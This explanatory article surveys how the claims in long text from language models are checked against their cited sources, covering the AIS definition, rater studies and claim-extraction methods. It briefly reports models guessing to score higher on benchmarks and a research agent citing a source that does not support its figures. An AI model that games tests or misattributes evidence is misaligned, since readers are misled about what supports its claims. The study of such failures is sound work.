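# Attribution in long-form text generated by language models: when is every claim supported by its cited evidence?

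## What attribution is, and why generated text needs it

In research on language models, a statement has attribution when the sources cited for it support it. Suppose a generated text gives the year a bridge opened and links to a newspaper article. The statement has attribution if the article gives that year for that bridge. It lacks attribution if the article is about a different bridge or if there is no link, even when the year is correct. Attribution also doesn't guarantee truth, because the article itself may give the wrong year.

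The property matters more now that language models write long documents full of citations. A deep research system, for instance, consists of one or more language-model agents that search the web and then write a long report with links to what they found. The links suggest to a reader that every claim in the report has a source behind it. (A claim is one assertion about the world that a person can check by itself; a sentence may hold several. A source is the document or passage that a citation points to.)

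Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary for attribution. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found 300 different metrics. Three quarters of the papers refer to citing, 62% to attributing and 13% to quoting, and some use more than one of these terms. Only two evaluation frameworks appeared in more than one study, so two papers that both report an "attribution score" may well have measured different things. Some of the attribution metrics in the survey do not require the text to contain citations, only that the retrieved documents contain support for it. For a reader who clicks on a link, the useful sense is the stricter one, in which the source that the text identifies has to support the claim.

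### How a model writes, and how documents reach it

A language model learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. It writes roughly one word at a time, and each new word depends on everything before it. The model can plan ahead to some extent. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Anthropic's model Claude picks a rhyme before it writes the line that leads up to it. But nothing in the process requires a document that supports the sentence. Training rewards good guesses at the next word, and the model must always supply a guess.

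In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They argue that because birthdays follow no pattern, a model cannot work out one that it has hardly seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers optimise for give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model can score higher by guessing.

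Developers train against this, with partial success. Anthropic's researchers traced a circuit in one Claude model that is active by default and makes the model refuse to answer. Internal activity tied to well-known names switches the circuit off. If the model has learned a name but no other facts about the person, the circuit can still switch off, and the model then produces an invented answer.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual way to combine retrieval with a language model, a search component finds documents that match the user's question and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer as a continuation of that input. This helps with facts that the training text lacked. But as Schreieder and colleagues point out, standard RAG has no mechanism that ties a given sentence to a given document, so developers have to add one to get attribution.

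Systems that use outside evidence add it at different points. Of the 126 such approaches in the survey, 58% retrieve documents before the model writes, and in another 20% the user supplies the documents. In 18%, the model writes first and the system then looks for sources that fit, so the citation may point to a page that had no part in producing the sentence. Whatever the order, the model can still fill a gap with material from its training. Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis also covers models that search and retrieve.

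### Truth, support, consistency and existence

People who complain that a model "made something up" may mean that the claim is false, that the cited source does not support it, that it departs from the material the model was given, or that the cited source does not exist. These failures often occur together, which is probably why people confuse them, but each can occur without at least some of the others.

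The existence of a cited source is the simplest thing to check, since it needs only a catalogue. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they counted only the excess over the rate before language models came into wide use. From that they estimated 146,932 invented citations in four collections of papers in 2025. This total is projected from data up to August, and it does not identify which references are invented. A separate study in *The Lancet* counted individual cases in biomedical papers. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), it found a fabricated reference in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. A sentence that cites an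 invented reference may still be true, but the reference gives it no support.

A real citation can still fail to support its claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, show an answer with the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope "captured the first direct image of an exoplanet". The linked NASA page is real, but it is about researchers using the telescope to confirm that a planet exists, which is a different achievement. Looking up the source in a catalogue would not reveal this error. The CiteTracer framework, described in *MuninAI* (2026), therefore treats whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim as separate questions.

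A claim can be consistent with everything a model has read without being supported by the source it cites. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes an agent in a deep research system that wrote that large public-pension investors hold roughly 6–7% of their assets in infrastructure, and cited an OECD survey. The figures were in the agent's input, but they came from other documents, and the OECD survey does not support them. A checker who compared the sentence with everything the agent had read, rather than with the survey alone, would miss the error.

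A model's answer can be false even though it agrees with what the model was given, or true even though it disagrees. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both cases with the Olympics, counting the training text as part of what a model was given. In the first case, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked for the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo, which agrees with its training data but has been false since the 2024 Games. In the second, the user supplies a document in which the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but inconsistent with the document.

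A claim can be well supported by its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on a personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, based on an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. If an answer cites Germain's page for the ranking, the citation exists, the page supports the claim, and the answer agrees with what the model retrieved, but the ranking is still false.

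The four properties are not fully independent, because a citation has to exist before it can support anything. But a claim can be supported by its source and still be false, or be true without having a source. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares deep research reports, handles this by having its judge give two verdicts on each claim, one based only on the sources the report cited and one that can use any evidence the checkers have gathered.

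### Where the demand for support comes from

Readers ultimately want claims to be true, but evaluators measure support mainly because it is easier to judge. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an early model that browsed the web to answer questions. People rated the model's answers, and rating the accuracy of arbitrary claims proved very challenging because claims can be technical, subjective or vague. It is much easier to decide whether a set of sources supports a claim, and easier to write an unambiguous procedure for doing so. The paper also describes references as "far from a panacea".

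Later evidence suggests that even experts have difficulty judging whether claims are true. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims in generated reports on questions from their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they instead judged evidence from increasingly capable checking agents. That is not quite the same task as judging a citation, but it also suggests that people judge evidence in front of them better than bare claims.

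The principle is older than language models. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check that the material in an article comes from a reliable published source. Editors may not add something without such a source, even if they are certain it is true. The policy was once worded "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". The source must also support the material directly, meaning that the information is explicitly present in it. Editors tag text "citation needed" when it has no source and "failed verification" when it has a source that does not support it.

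Liu and colleagues took the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia and applied it to search engines that answer in prose. Wikipedia requires inline citations only for quotations and for material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Liu and colleagues require them for every statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Unlike Wikipedia's standard, theirs doesn't require the source to be reliable. To judge support, they used Rashkin and colleagues' formal definition, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS).

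US medical law includes a similar requirement. A 2016 statute exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA's current guidance on the exemption is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition, described in the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation and not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. This condition is broader than a requirement for citations, because it covers any grounds a person can inspect, but its rationale is much the same as that for attribution.

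### From one sentence to a hundred claims

A short answer is easy to check. A user who asks when a bridge opened and gets one sentence with one link can open the link and look for the year.

A long report is hard to check in full. Huang and colleagues note that a single report may contain hundreds of claims and that one claim can take hours to verify. Few readers will check them all, and Germain observes that people rarely click on the links in AI answers. Spot checks can miss unsupported claims. If five claims in a hundred lack support, a reader who opens ten links may well find nothing wrong, and still won't know where the five unsupported claims are. Even one such claim means that the text doesn't support every claim it makes.

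Even a very short passage shows how uneven support can be. The following one is invented, as are its sources:

> The Halden bridge opened in 1931. By 1960 it carried about 4,000 vehicles a day, and in 1962 it closed for repairs.[1] The repairs cost twice as much as the bridge itself.[1][2] It remains the most important crossing in the region.

Source 1: "The Halden bridge was built for £40,000 and opened in 1931. By 1960 some 4,000 vehicles crossed it each day."

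Source 2: "The Halden bridge closed in 1962 for repairs costing £80,000."

The passage reads smoothly, and at a glance its citation markers suggest a careful writer, but the two sources support some of its claims better than others. Source 1 gives the opening year and the traffic figure in nearly the same words, and Source 2 reports the closure. Each source gives one of the two prices, but neither compares them. Neither source mentions other crossings in the region.

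Testing that impression takes four steps. First, a checker divides the text into claims, since one sentence can be partly right. The checker then pairs each claim with the citations meant to cover it. This can be hard because some claims carry no marker and rely on a citation in an earlier sentence or even an earlier section. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert-style reports, handles such claims. Next, a judge, either a person or a model, reads each source and decides whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. Finally, the checker combines the verdicts into a score. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), for example, each pair of claim and source gets 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, and the report's score is the average.

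## The formal definition: "according to the source"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the definition that Liu and colleagues borrowed for their study of search engines. The definition rests on a test any English speaker can apply, which is to put "according to the source" in front of a sentence and ask whether the result is right. At the time, researchers studying unsupported statements in summaries, chatbot replies and table descriptions used inconsistent terms, and detailed instructions for raters were hard to find. Rashkin's team wanted one definition for all of these tasks, and named it Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS).

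### Sentences that stand alone

The simplest case is a declarative sentence that a reader who knows the time of writing can interpret without any surrounding text. Rashkin and colleagues call this a standalone proposition. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" qualifies. "He was 25 years old" doesn't, because "he" could be anyone, and neither does "George Harrison was 25 years old", because it leaves out when.

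The sentence "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" can be judged true or false only together with a date. Harrison died in November 2001, so the sentence was false in 2010 and true in 2021. The definition therefore applies to a pair (s, t), where s is the sentence and t is the time at which a reader should interpret it.

The remaining ingredients are a corpus K, which is any body of material such as a set of web pages, and a set of parts P, which are the passages in K that the system points to. The pair (s, t) is AIS if and only if

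1. the system provides P along with s, and
2. (s, t) is attributable to P.

"Attributable" means that a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to P, s", interpreting s relative to t. Under the first condition, even if perfect evidence for s exists in K, s isn't AIS unless the system points to it.

In the worked example, K is all of Wikipedia, t is noon on 21 December 2021, and P is a single paragraph. The paragraph gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates the release of his debut solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, to November 1968. The sentence being tested gives his age when the album came out. The number 25 appears in the paragraph only as a day of the month, so the hearer has to calculate his age. Harrison turned 25 in February 1968, so he was 25 that November. A hearer can reasonably affirm that this was his age according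 to the paragraph, so the sentence is attributable. The definition allows arithmetic and some other reasoning, including combining several parts of P.

### Why "according to" and not "given"

The wording of the test lets a rater affirm "According to P, s" while believing that s is false, which is how AIS keeps support separate from truth. *Talking about Sources*, by the linguists Kaufmann and Kaufmann, compares "according to" with "given", using the example of a newspaper article about an election. Someone who says "according to the article, Mary was re-elected" can add that they wouldn't be surprised if she wasn't, but someone who says "given the article, Mary must have been re-elected" can't, because "given" commits the speaker to the conclusion. The AIS instructions accordingly require raters to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy.

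"Given" would also allow too much evidence. Kaufmann and Kaufmann imagine a newspaper whose editors oppose Mary and would play down any success of hers. The day after the election, its lead article is about the annual meeting of the American Hydrangea Society. A reader who knows about the editors can conclude, given the article, that Mary must have won. But it would be absurd to say that, according to the article, she won. A citation to the article would therefore fail the AIS test, even though the article is evidence for the claim.

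On their analysis, "according to X, p" is true when the content of X entails p, or CONTENT(X) ⊆ p. This means that p holds in every possible situation that fits the content of X. The definition covers Harrison's age, since he is not 26 in any situation that fits both dates. Taken literally, it also makes "Seventeen is a prime number" true according to the Harrison paragraph, because that sentence is true in every possible situation, but few people would accept this result. AIS avoids it by using what a hearer would affirm as the test, though the answer then depends on the hearer.

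### Sentences in context

Most sentences in real text depend on context for their meaning. Suppose a user asks a system what Harrison's first solo album was, gets the title and release date, and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old".

A rater can't judge that reply as it stands, because it identifies neither the person nor the date and so makes no definite claim to compare with the source. The instructions require raters to work out what information a response provides from the conversation alone, so they can't look for a suitable "he" in the Wikipedia paragraph. If they could, the source would supply the sentence's meaning as well as the evidence for it, and a vague sentence could pass because the rater had read it charitably.

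The definition handles such sentences with the explicature, a notion from linguistics. Let the context c be all the text before the sentence s, plus the time t. The explicature E(c, s) is a restatement of s that a reader can interpret without the earlier text and that is true in exactly the same circumstances as s is in its context. Strictly, E(c, s) is a set, because several wordings may work equally well. For "he was 25 years old", the explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The fragment "25 years old" would have the same explicature. The rater applies the "according to" test to the explicature. Raters in the study formed these restatements in their heads, though models can also rewrite sentences this way.

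Some sentences have no explicature. If the system had answered the question about Harrison's age with "the band was The Beatles", the user couldn't have told which band it meant, since no band had come up. "It was 25" is too garbled to count as a statement about a person's age. In such cases E(c, s) = NULL, and the sentence is uninterpretable.

In the full definition, a sentence s in a context c is AIS if and only if it meets four conditions:

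1. The system provides a set of parts P of some corpus K along with s.
2. The sentence is interpretable, so E(c, s) ≠ NULL.
3. The explicature is a standalone proposition.
4. The explicature, interpreted relative to t, passes the same "according to" test against P as before.

The third condition rules out questions. "Have you heard that album?" has a clear explicature, but no source can support a question. Commands and requests also fall outside the definition, so if a report ends with instructions to the reader, AIS applies only to the findings.

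The last sentence of the Halden passage, "It remains the most important crossing in the region", takes some work to put in this form. "It" refers to the bridge, "remains" depends on the time of writing, and "the region" presumably means the area around the bridge. A reasonable explicature is "The Halden bridge is still the most important crossing in the area around it", interpreted at the time of writing. This meets the second and third conditions. The sentence has no citation marker of its own, so it meets the first condition only if the markers in the previous sentence extend to it.

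### The human study

Rashkin and colleagues then tested whether people could apply the definition consistently. They took model outputs from three tasks: answering questions in a conversation (QReCC and Wizard of Wikipedia), summarising news articles (CNN/DM) and describing part of a table (ToTTo). The nine full-time raters, based in Hyderabad and without a background in linguistics, first completed pilot rounds in which they had to justify every verdict in writing. Five of them then rated each output, and the majority verdict was used.

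Each rating had two stages. The rater first saw the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and judged whether all of the output's information was interpretable. If it was, the rater then saw the source and judged whether it fully supported all of that information. The researchers withheld the source at first because people try to make sense of what they read, and raters who could see the source might use it to fill in missing context and forgive an unclear sentence.

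The instructions for the second stage were strict. In one example, a system's answer dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904", but the source gives only 1904, so the answer isn't fully attributable. In another, the answer says six basketball players each won an award four times, but the source credits only two of them with four wins and the others with three. Misleading wording or missing context also counted against an output, even if the change from the source was slight.

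Raters could also flag and skip an item, for instance if the text was corrupted or the source required expert knowledge to understand. The results therefore provide little evidence about technical sources, which a deep research report may well cite.

The table below shows the share of interpretable outputs that raters judged fully supported, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest, and the same share for each dataset's reference texts. The last column shows the raters' agreement on support as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

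| Dataset | Task | Models | Reference texts | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | Conversation | 21.8–87.9% | 87.8% | 0.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Conversation | 19.8–92.4% | 15.6% | 0.79 |
| CNN/DM | News summaries | 87.2–99.4% | 54.1% | 0.69 |
| ToTTo | Tables | 85.1–88.6% | 91.0% | 0.74 |

These models are out of date, so the scores are mainly useful as a check on the measure. They do seem to vary as they should. On QReCC, fine-tuned models given the source document scored about 87–88%, while similar models without it scored 22–25%. Among the summarisers, the one that copied sentences from the article scored 99.4%, and the one that wrote its own scored 87.2%.

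The low scores of some reference texts are more surprising. The news summaries came from highlights that journalists had written for their own articles, yet barely half of the interpretable ones were fully supported. One included the claim that the football club Blackpool was bottom of its league, a detail missing from the article. The journalist may have assumed that sports readers already knew it. In Wizard of Wikipedia, people could chat freely and often added opinions and personal stories that no document could support.

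The support percentages leave out uninterpretable outputs, which can make a poor model look better than it is. One small model on QReCC scored 82.6% for support, but raters could interpret only 43% of its answers, so just over a third of all its answers were both interpretable and supported.

Agreement on support was good, with any two raters giving the same verdict 88–92% of the time. Agreement on interpretability varied more, with an alpha of 0.91 on QReCC but only 0.46 on the news summaries. Two of the researchers also rated 50 examples from each of those two datasets, discussed them and agreed on a joint verdict. Against these expert verdicts, the raters' alpha for support fell to 0.54 on QReCC and 0.61 on the summaries. Their alpha for the interpretability of summaries was −0.04, no better than chance.

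Most of the disagreements involved vague text, and the raters were more lenient than the experts. For example, one answer named John Mayer as the creator of a charitable fund. In the document, the creator appeared only as "mayer", and the full name came only in a later mention of items for auction. The raters accepted the answer, but the experts did not, because the creator might have been a different Mayer. The raters agreed with each other quite well, but they applied a somewhat looser standard than the experts intended.

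Interpretability may be easier to judge with more structure. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists used a detailed list of types to look for ambiguities that would make summary sentences hard to evaluate. Two experts then reviewed their answers and made the final decision. The reported agreement was about 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, but the process required a lot of expert work for each sentence.

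### Whose judgement, and how sure?

Real hearers are not generic, because they differ in what they know. Rashkin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a source that gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The sentence being tested gives the full running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, and no harder than working out Harrison's age. But a fan would affirm the sentence without noticing that it also requires knowing that these three films make up the trilogy, which the source doesn't state, and assuming that all three times refer to the theatrical editions.

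The researchers told raters to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text. This narrows the problem, but reading anything requires some background knowledge. The researchers had to add rules about names, such as whether a surname is enough to identify a person. Even then, when a source referred to "she" and "veneman" and the answer was about Ann Veneman, three of five raters rejected the answer and two accepted it.

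Even when annotators choose the same label, they sometimes interpret the text differently. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) points this out for the task of judging whether one text follows from another. In AIS terms, these annotators have given the same verdict on two different explicatures.

If the hearer is a language model, its own knowledge may interfere with its judgment. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes an experiment in which models graded answers against a reference answer that the researchers had swapped for another. The models graded less accurately when the new reference conflicted with what they had learned in training, but this loss of accuracy almost disappeared when the two agreed, so the models could evidently do the task. Grading an answer isn't the same as checking a citation, but AIS also requires the judge to set aside personal beliefs and go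 by the document. A model may have difficulty doing so precisely when the document is wrong or unusual.

The definition doesn't fix the "chosen level of confidence", and researchers usually set it by counting votes. Rashkin and colleagues went by the majority of five raters. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023), three people rated each answer, and two votes in favour were enough. But the definition refers to how sure one hearer is, which a vote count doesn't measure, since five raters who are each barely convinced will produce a unanimous yes.

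More raters won't necessarily settle a disputed case. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) summarises work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who had people rate on a scale how strongly one text implies another. Even in datasets with high reported agreement, some examples divided people because they understood the situation differently. Subject experts can disagree too. In *NewsBench* (2026), domain experts who verified claims in AI-written news reached an alpha of only 0.39 on the test set. One claim was that most states openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence was enough for "most states", because the claim doesn't specify how many governments have to be on record.

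Keeping the individual votes therefore seems better than reporting only the majority verdict. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that later users might separate the unanimous cases from those where the raters disagreed.

### How much inference is allowed?

The definition also leaves open how far a sentence may go beyond the words of its source. Harrison's age is acceptable and "late 1904" is not, but many claims fall somewhere between the two. In one example from *FECT* (2025), a study of claims about customer-service conversations, a customer wrote that they were concerned because a membership card hadn't arrived, and the claim to check described the customer as frustrated. Some raters took the message as expressing only concern, while others assumed that the concern had led to frustration. Yet raters could agree on a claim that a customer was satisfied with a plan, even though no message said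 so outright. Agreement evidently depends on how natural the inference is as well as on whether the source states it.

Later researchers differ on how much inference to allow. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) instructs a model judge to accept paraphrase and direct inference, but the inference must be strictly logical and use no outside knowledge. The judge in *LLMpedia* (2026) accepts a claim that the evidence states or that "follows directly" from the evidence. The claim about the 558-minute trilogy should fail under the first rule, because the source doesn't identify the three films as the trilogy, but it could well pass under the second.

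Either rule is compatible with AIS. Rashkin and colleagues write that users of the framework have to decide where to draw the line. In their instructions, they suggest a standard from the ethics handbook of the US broadcaster NPR, which is whether the person who wrote the source would agree with the interpretation of it. This test works well for catching distortion, but it is less useful for judging a correct calculation that the writer of the source never made.

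### From one sentence to a whole text

The full definition covers one sentence at a time. Rashkin and colleagues say that extending it to several sentences "should be relatively straightforward", but they leave this for later. The extension would require revising the definitions of explicature, standalone proposition and attributable statement.

This hardly matters for a two-sentence reply, but in a long report the context of a sentence is everything before it, which may be thousands of words. A phrase like "the second group" may refer to something from several sections earlier, and a rater who has forgotten that section will form the wrong explicature before opening the source. The text needed to interpret a sentence may also come after it. The formal context contains only the preceding sentences, though according to a footnote, including the following ones would be equally plausible. Under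 the rating guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, raters judge one sentence of a deep research report at a time but look for its citations in the surrounding text, including any list of references at the end.

The human study did rate outputs of several sentences, but it treated each output as a unit that failed if any part lacked support. This makes sense for a short answer, where one invented detail may spoil the whole answer. But a report with 200 claims fails whether one claim lacks support or all of them do, and the reader can't tell from the rating which claims are unsupported. The Halden passage fails under this rule if its last sentence has no support, even though Source 1 gives the opening year almost word for word.

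Later work has mostly applied AIS to smaller units. The raters in *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) gave each sentence 1 if its citations fully supported it and 0 otherwise. *LAQuer* (2025) applies the test to single facts, each rewritten to stand alone, and averages the scores. A report with one unsupported claim in 200 then scores 99.5%, which is more informative than failing the whole report.

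But judging each statement separately can miss errors in how the statements combine. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge each news summary as a whole because two supported statements can together convey something false, for instance if they appear in the wrong order. Suppose an article reports that a mayor resigned in March and that auditors arrived in May. If a summary reads "Auditors arrived at the town hall. The mayor resigned," the article supports both sentences, but most readers will conclude that the audit led to the resignation.

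## Dividing a long text into claims that can be checked

A checker applying the "according to" test to a long report must first choose the unit of text to test, which can be anything from the whole report to its smallest assertion. Each choice obscures something about how well the cited evidence supports the report.

A single verdict on a whole answer doesn't show which parts are unsupported. Checking each sentence is more precise, but one sentence may mix supported and unsupported assertions. The second sentence of the Halden passage gives a traffic figure for 1960 and a closure in 1962, which could come from different sources. Splitting it at the comma leaves the clause "in 1962 it closed for repairs", which can't be checked until someone specifies what "it" refers to. The smallest unit in common use is the atomic claim, a short statement containing one piece of information. Atomic claims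 are easy to look up, but they can lose conditions and connections in the original sentence.

The Halden passage contains five claims:

1. The Halden bridge opened in 1931.
2. By 1960 the Halden bridge carried about 4,000 vehicles a day.
3. The Halden bridge closed for repairs in 1962.
4. The 1962 repairs to the Halden bridge cost twice as much as the bridge itself.
5. The Halden bridge is still the most important crossing in the area around it.

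Splitting a text into claims has no natural end point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. This can be split into one claim for each state, but also into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

Different methods therefore extract different numbers of claims from the same text. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which the average ranged from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. These differences can change a text's score, because most scores are the share of claims that are supported. A text with five claims, one of them unsupported, scores 80%. If the method splits one of the supported claims into four trivial ones, the same text scores 87.5%, because seven of its eight claims are now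 supported.

### From sentences to claims

Many current methods build on FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on generated biographies. A language model breaks the text into atomic claims, and a second step checks each one against Wikipedia. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that this works poorly on other kinds of text. FActScore leaves pronouns in place, so it extracts claims like "His notable film credits include The Game", which don't identify the person. It also extracts everything, including opinions and comparisons that no evidence could settle. FActScore's successor SAFE added one step to rewrite vague references and another to drop irrelevant claims, but the second also removed claims worth checking.

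VeriScore, the method of Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The model's input includes up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after, so it can replace pronouns with what they refer to. Three annotators compared VeriScore's output with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. The number of claims also varied sensibly with the type of text, with 2.31 per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books and only 0.03 when it wrote stories.

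Claimify, developed by Metropolitansky and Larson, extracts claims in separate stages. In the selection stage, a model reads a sentence with the user's question and the surrounding text, and decides whether the sentence asserts anything that evidence could confirm or refute. If only part of the sentence can be checked, the model keeps that part. For instance, it cuts the adjective from a sentence about a neutron star reaching "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, but keeps the number. The model answers three times, and the sentence moves to the next stage if the model finds something verifiable at least twice.

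In the next step, disambiguation, the model checks for words with an unclear reference and for grammar that allows several readings. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies saw both advances or that each saw one. If the context would lead most readers to the same interpretation, the model rewrites the sentence to make that interpretation explicit. Otherwise, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

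The remaining sentences go to a decomposition stage, where the model splits them and adds missing context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets help a later judge, because words the model inferred are less reliable than words in the text.

The last job is to remove duplicates. Identical claims are easy to find, but overlapping ones are harder. From one passage, SAFE extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The fact that it is a Napoleonic museum therefore counts three times. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, detects such overlap by testing whether one claim entails another and grouping the claims that do. The measure of variety is then the entropy

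−Σ P(C) log P(C),

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. Four claims in one group score 0, and four unrelated claims score log 4. Since a splitter could get a high score by inventing unrelated claims, Huang also measures whether the original text entails each claim and whether the claims together cover the text.

In the Halden passage, these steps replace "it" with the bridge, attach a date to "the repairs" and split the second sentence in two. There are no duplicates. Claimify might well drop the last sentence at the selection stage, because its developers' guidelines for human annotators treat general remarks about importance as opinion. Nobody would then compare that sentence with a source.

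### What extractors miss

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four claim extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. All four ran on GPT-4o, which also did most of the grading, and the researchers checked samples by hand. One extractor, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. In the table, "entailed" is the share of extracted claims that follow from the original text. The last two columns show how much of the verifiable content each method captured and how much of the unverifiable content it left out.

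| Extractor | Claims | Entailed | Verifiable content captured | Unverifiable content left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

The better extractors rarely invent claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes a manual review of 410 extracted claims, of which only one misstated the original and 13 needed more context to make sense. But extractors also miss claims. VeriScore left out over two fifths of the verifiable content, and even Claimify left out about an eighth.

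Omissions are a serious problem when checking whether every claim in a report has support, because a missed claim gets no verdict. A report can therefore score 100% and still contain unsupported claims. A badly worded claim at least reaches the judge, who may notice the problem.

An extractor can also hide an error by correcting it. Huang describes a text that gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the extractor substitutes the right date, the judge will approve a claim that isn't in the text.

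### How much context to add

Choi and colleagues defined decontextualisation in 2021 as adding context to a sentence so that it stands alone and keeps its original meaning. The result is in effect a written explicature. They told annotators to make minimal edits but, as Gunjal and Durrett point out, did not explain how to choose between several possible edits.

How a claim identifies its subject can affect whether it is judged to be supported. Suppose a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson says that she was a medallist at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a page about someone else with that name might seem to support the claim. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" solves this problem. Adding her date of birth and her club would identify her more precisely, but a source would then have to confirm those details too.

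Gunjal and Durrett call a claim with the right amount of context a molecular fact, and define it by two criteria. The rewritten claim must mean the same on its own as the original did in context, and of the versions that meet this criterion, it must be the one that the most documents fully support. Nobody can count these documents in practice, so their method asks a model whether the subject's name is ambiguous and, if it is, adds a distinguishing detail such as a profession. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this method relies on the model's own knowledge, which may be wrong, and forces the model to resolve ambiguities that the text leaves open.

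To measure the harm from adding too much detail to claims, Gunjal and Durrett rewrote claims from ChatGPT answers and generated articles that supported the original claim but not a detail added in the rewriting. For example, one claim gave an album's release year, and the rewritten version also called the album a compilation. An article that confirmed the year but didn't mention a compilation would support the original claim but not the rewritten one. After human review, they found this problem in 1.7% of claims rewritten with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% of those rewritten with a simpler one. Even a low rate can matter because a biography may contain dozens of claims.

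They also tested the harm from adding too little context, using 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% for the bare atomic claims, 76.2% with the simple prompt, 73.4% with SAFE's and 74.7% for molecular facts. Adding context clearly helped, and the simple prompt, which adds the most, had the highest overall accuracy. Molecular facts did best on claims that humans had judged unsupported, though their accuracy there was only 38.8%. Their advantage is that they achieve nearly the same overall accuracy as the simple prompt with fewer unnecessary details. In a sample of 25 claims, reviewers judged that 24% of the molecular facts contained too much, compared with 56% for the simple prompt.

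Unnecessary details are especially harmful when the judge may consult only the cited source. If an extractor rewrote the first Halden claim as "The Halden bridge, which closed in 1962, opened in 1931", Source 1 would no longer fully support it, even though the original sentence was only about the opening.

Metropolitansky and Larson propose judging whether a claim has enough context by whether adding more would change the verdict. In their example, John Smith defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor produces "John Smith supports government regulations". This reads well on its own, but a fact-checker may find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and call the claim false. To test a claim, they write a second version with as much context as possible, search for evidence for both versions, and compare the verdicts. With Google as the search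 engine, Claimify's claims passed 80.6% of the time and the other methods' about 78%, so the methods differ much less on this test than in how much they miss.

### Which statements need a citation

Researchers disagree about which statements to check. Liu, Zhang and Liang's rule for search engines covers every statement about the external world. Many later pipelines instead use a "citation needed" test to determine whether a statement without a citation needs one.

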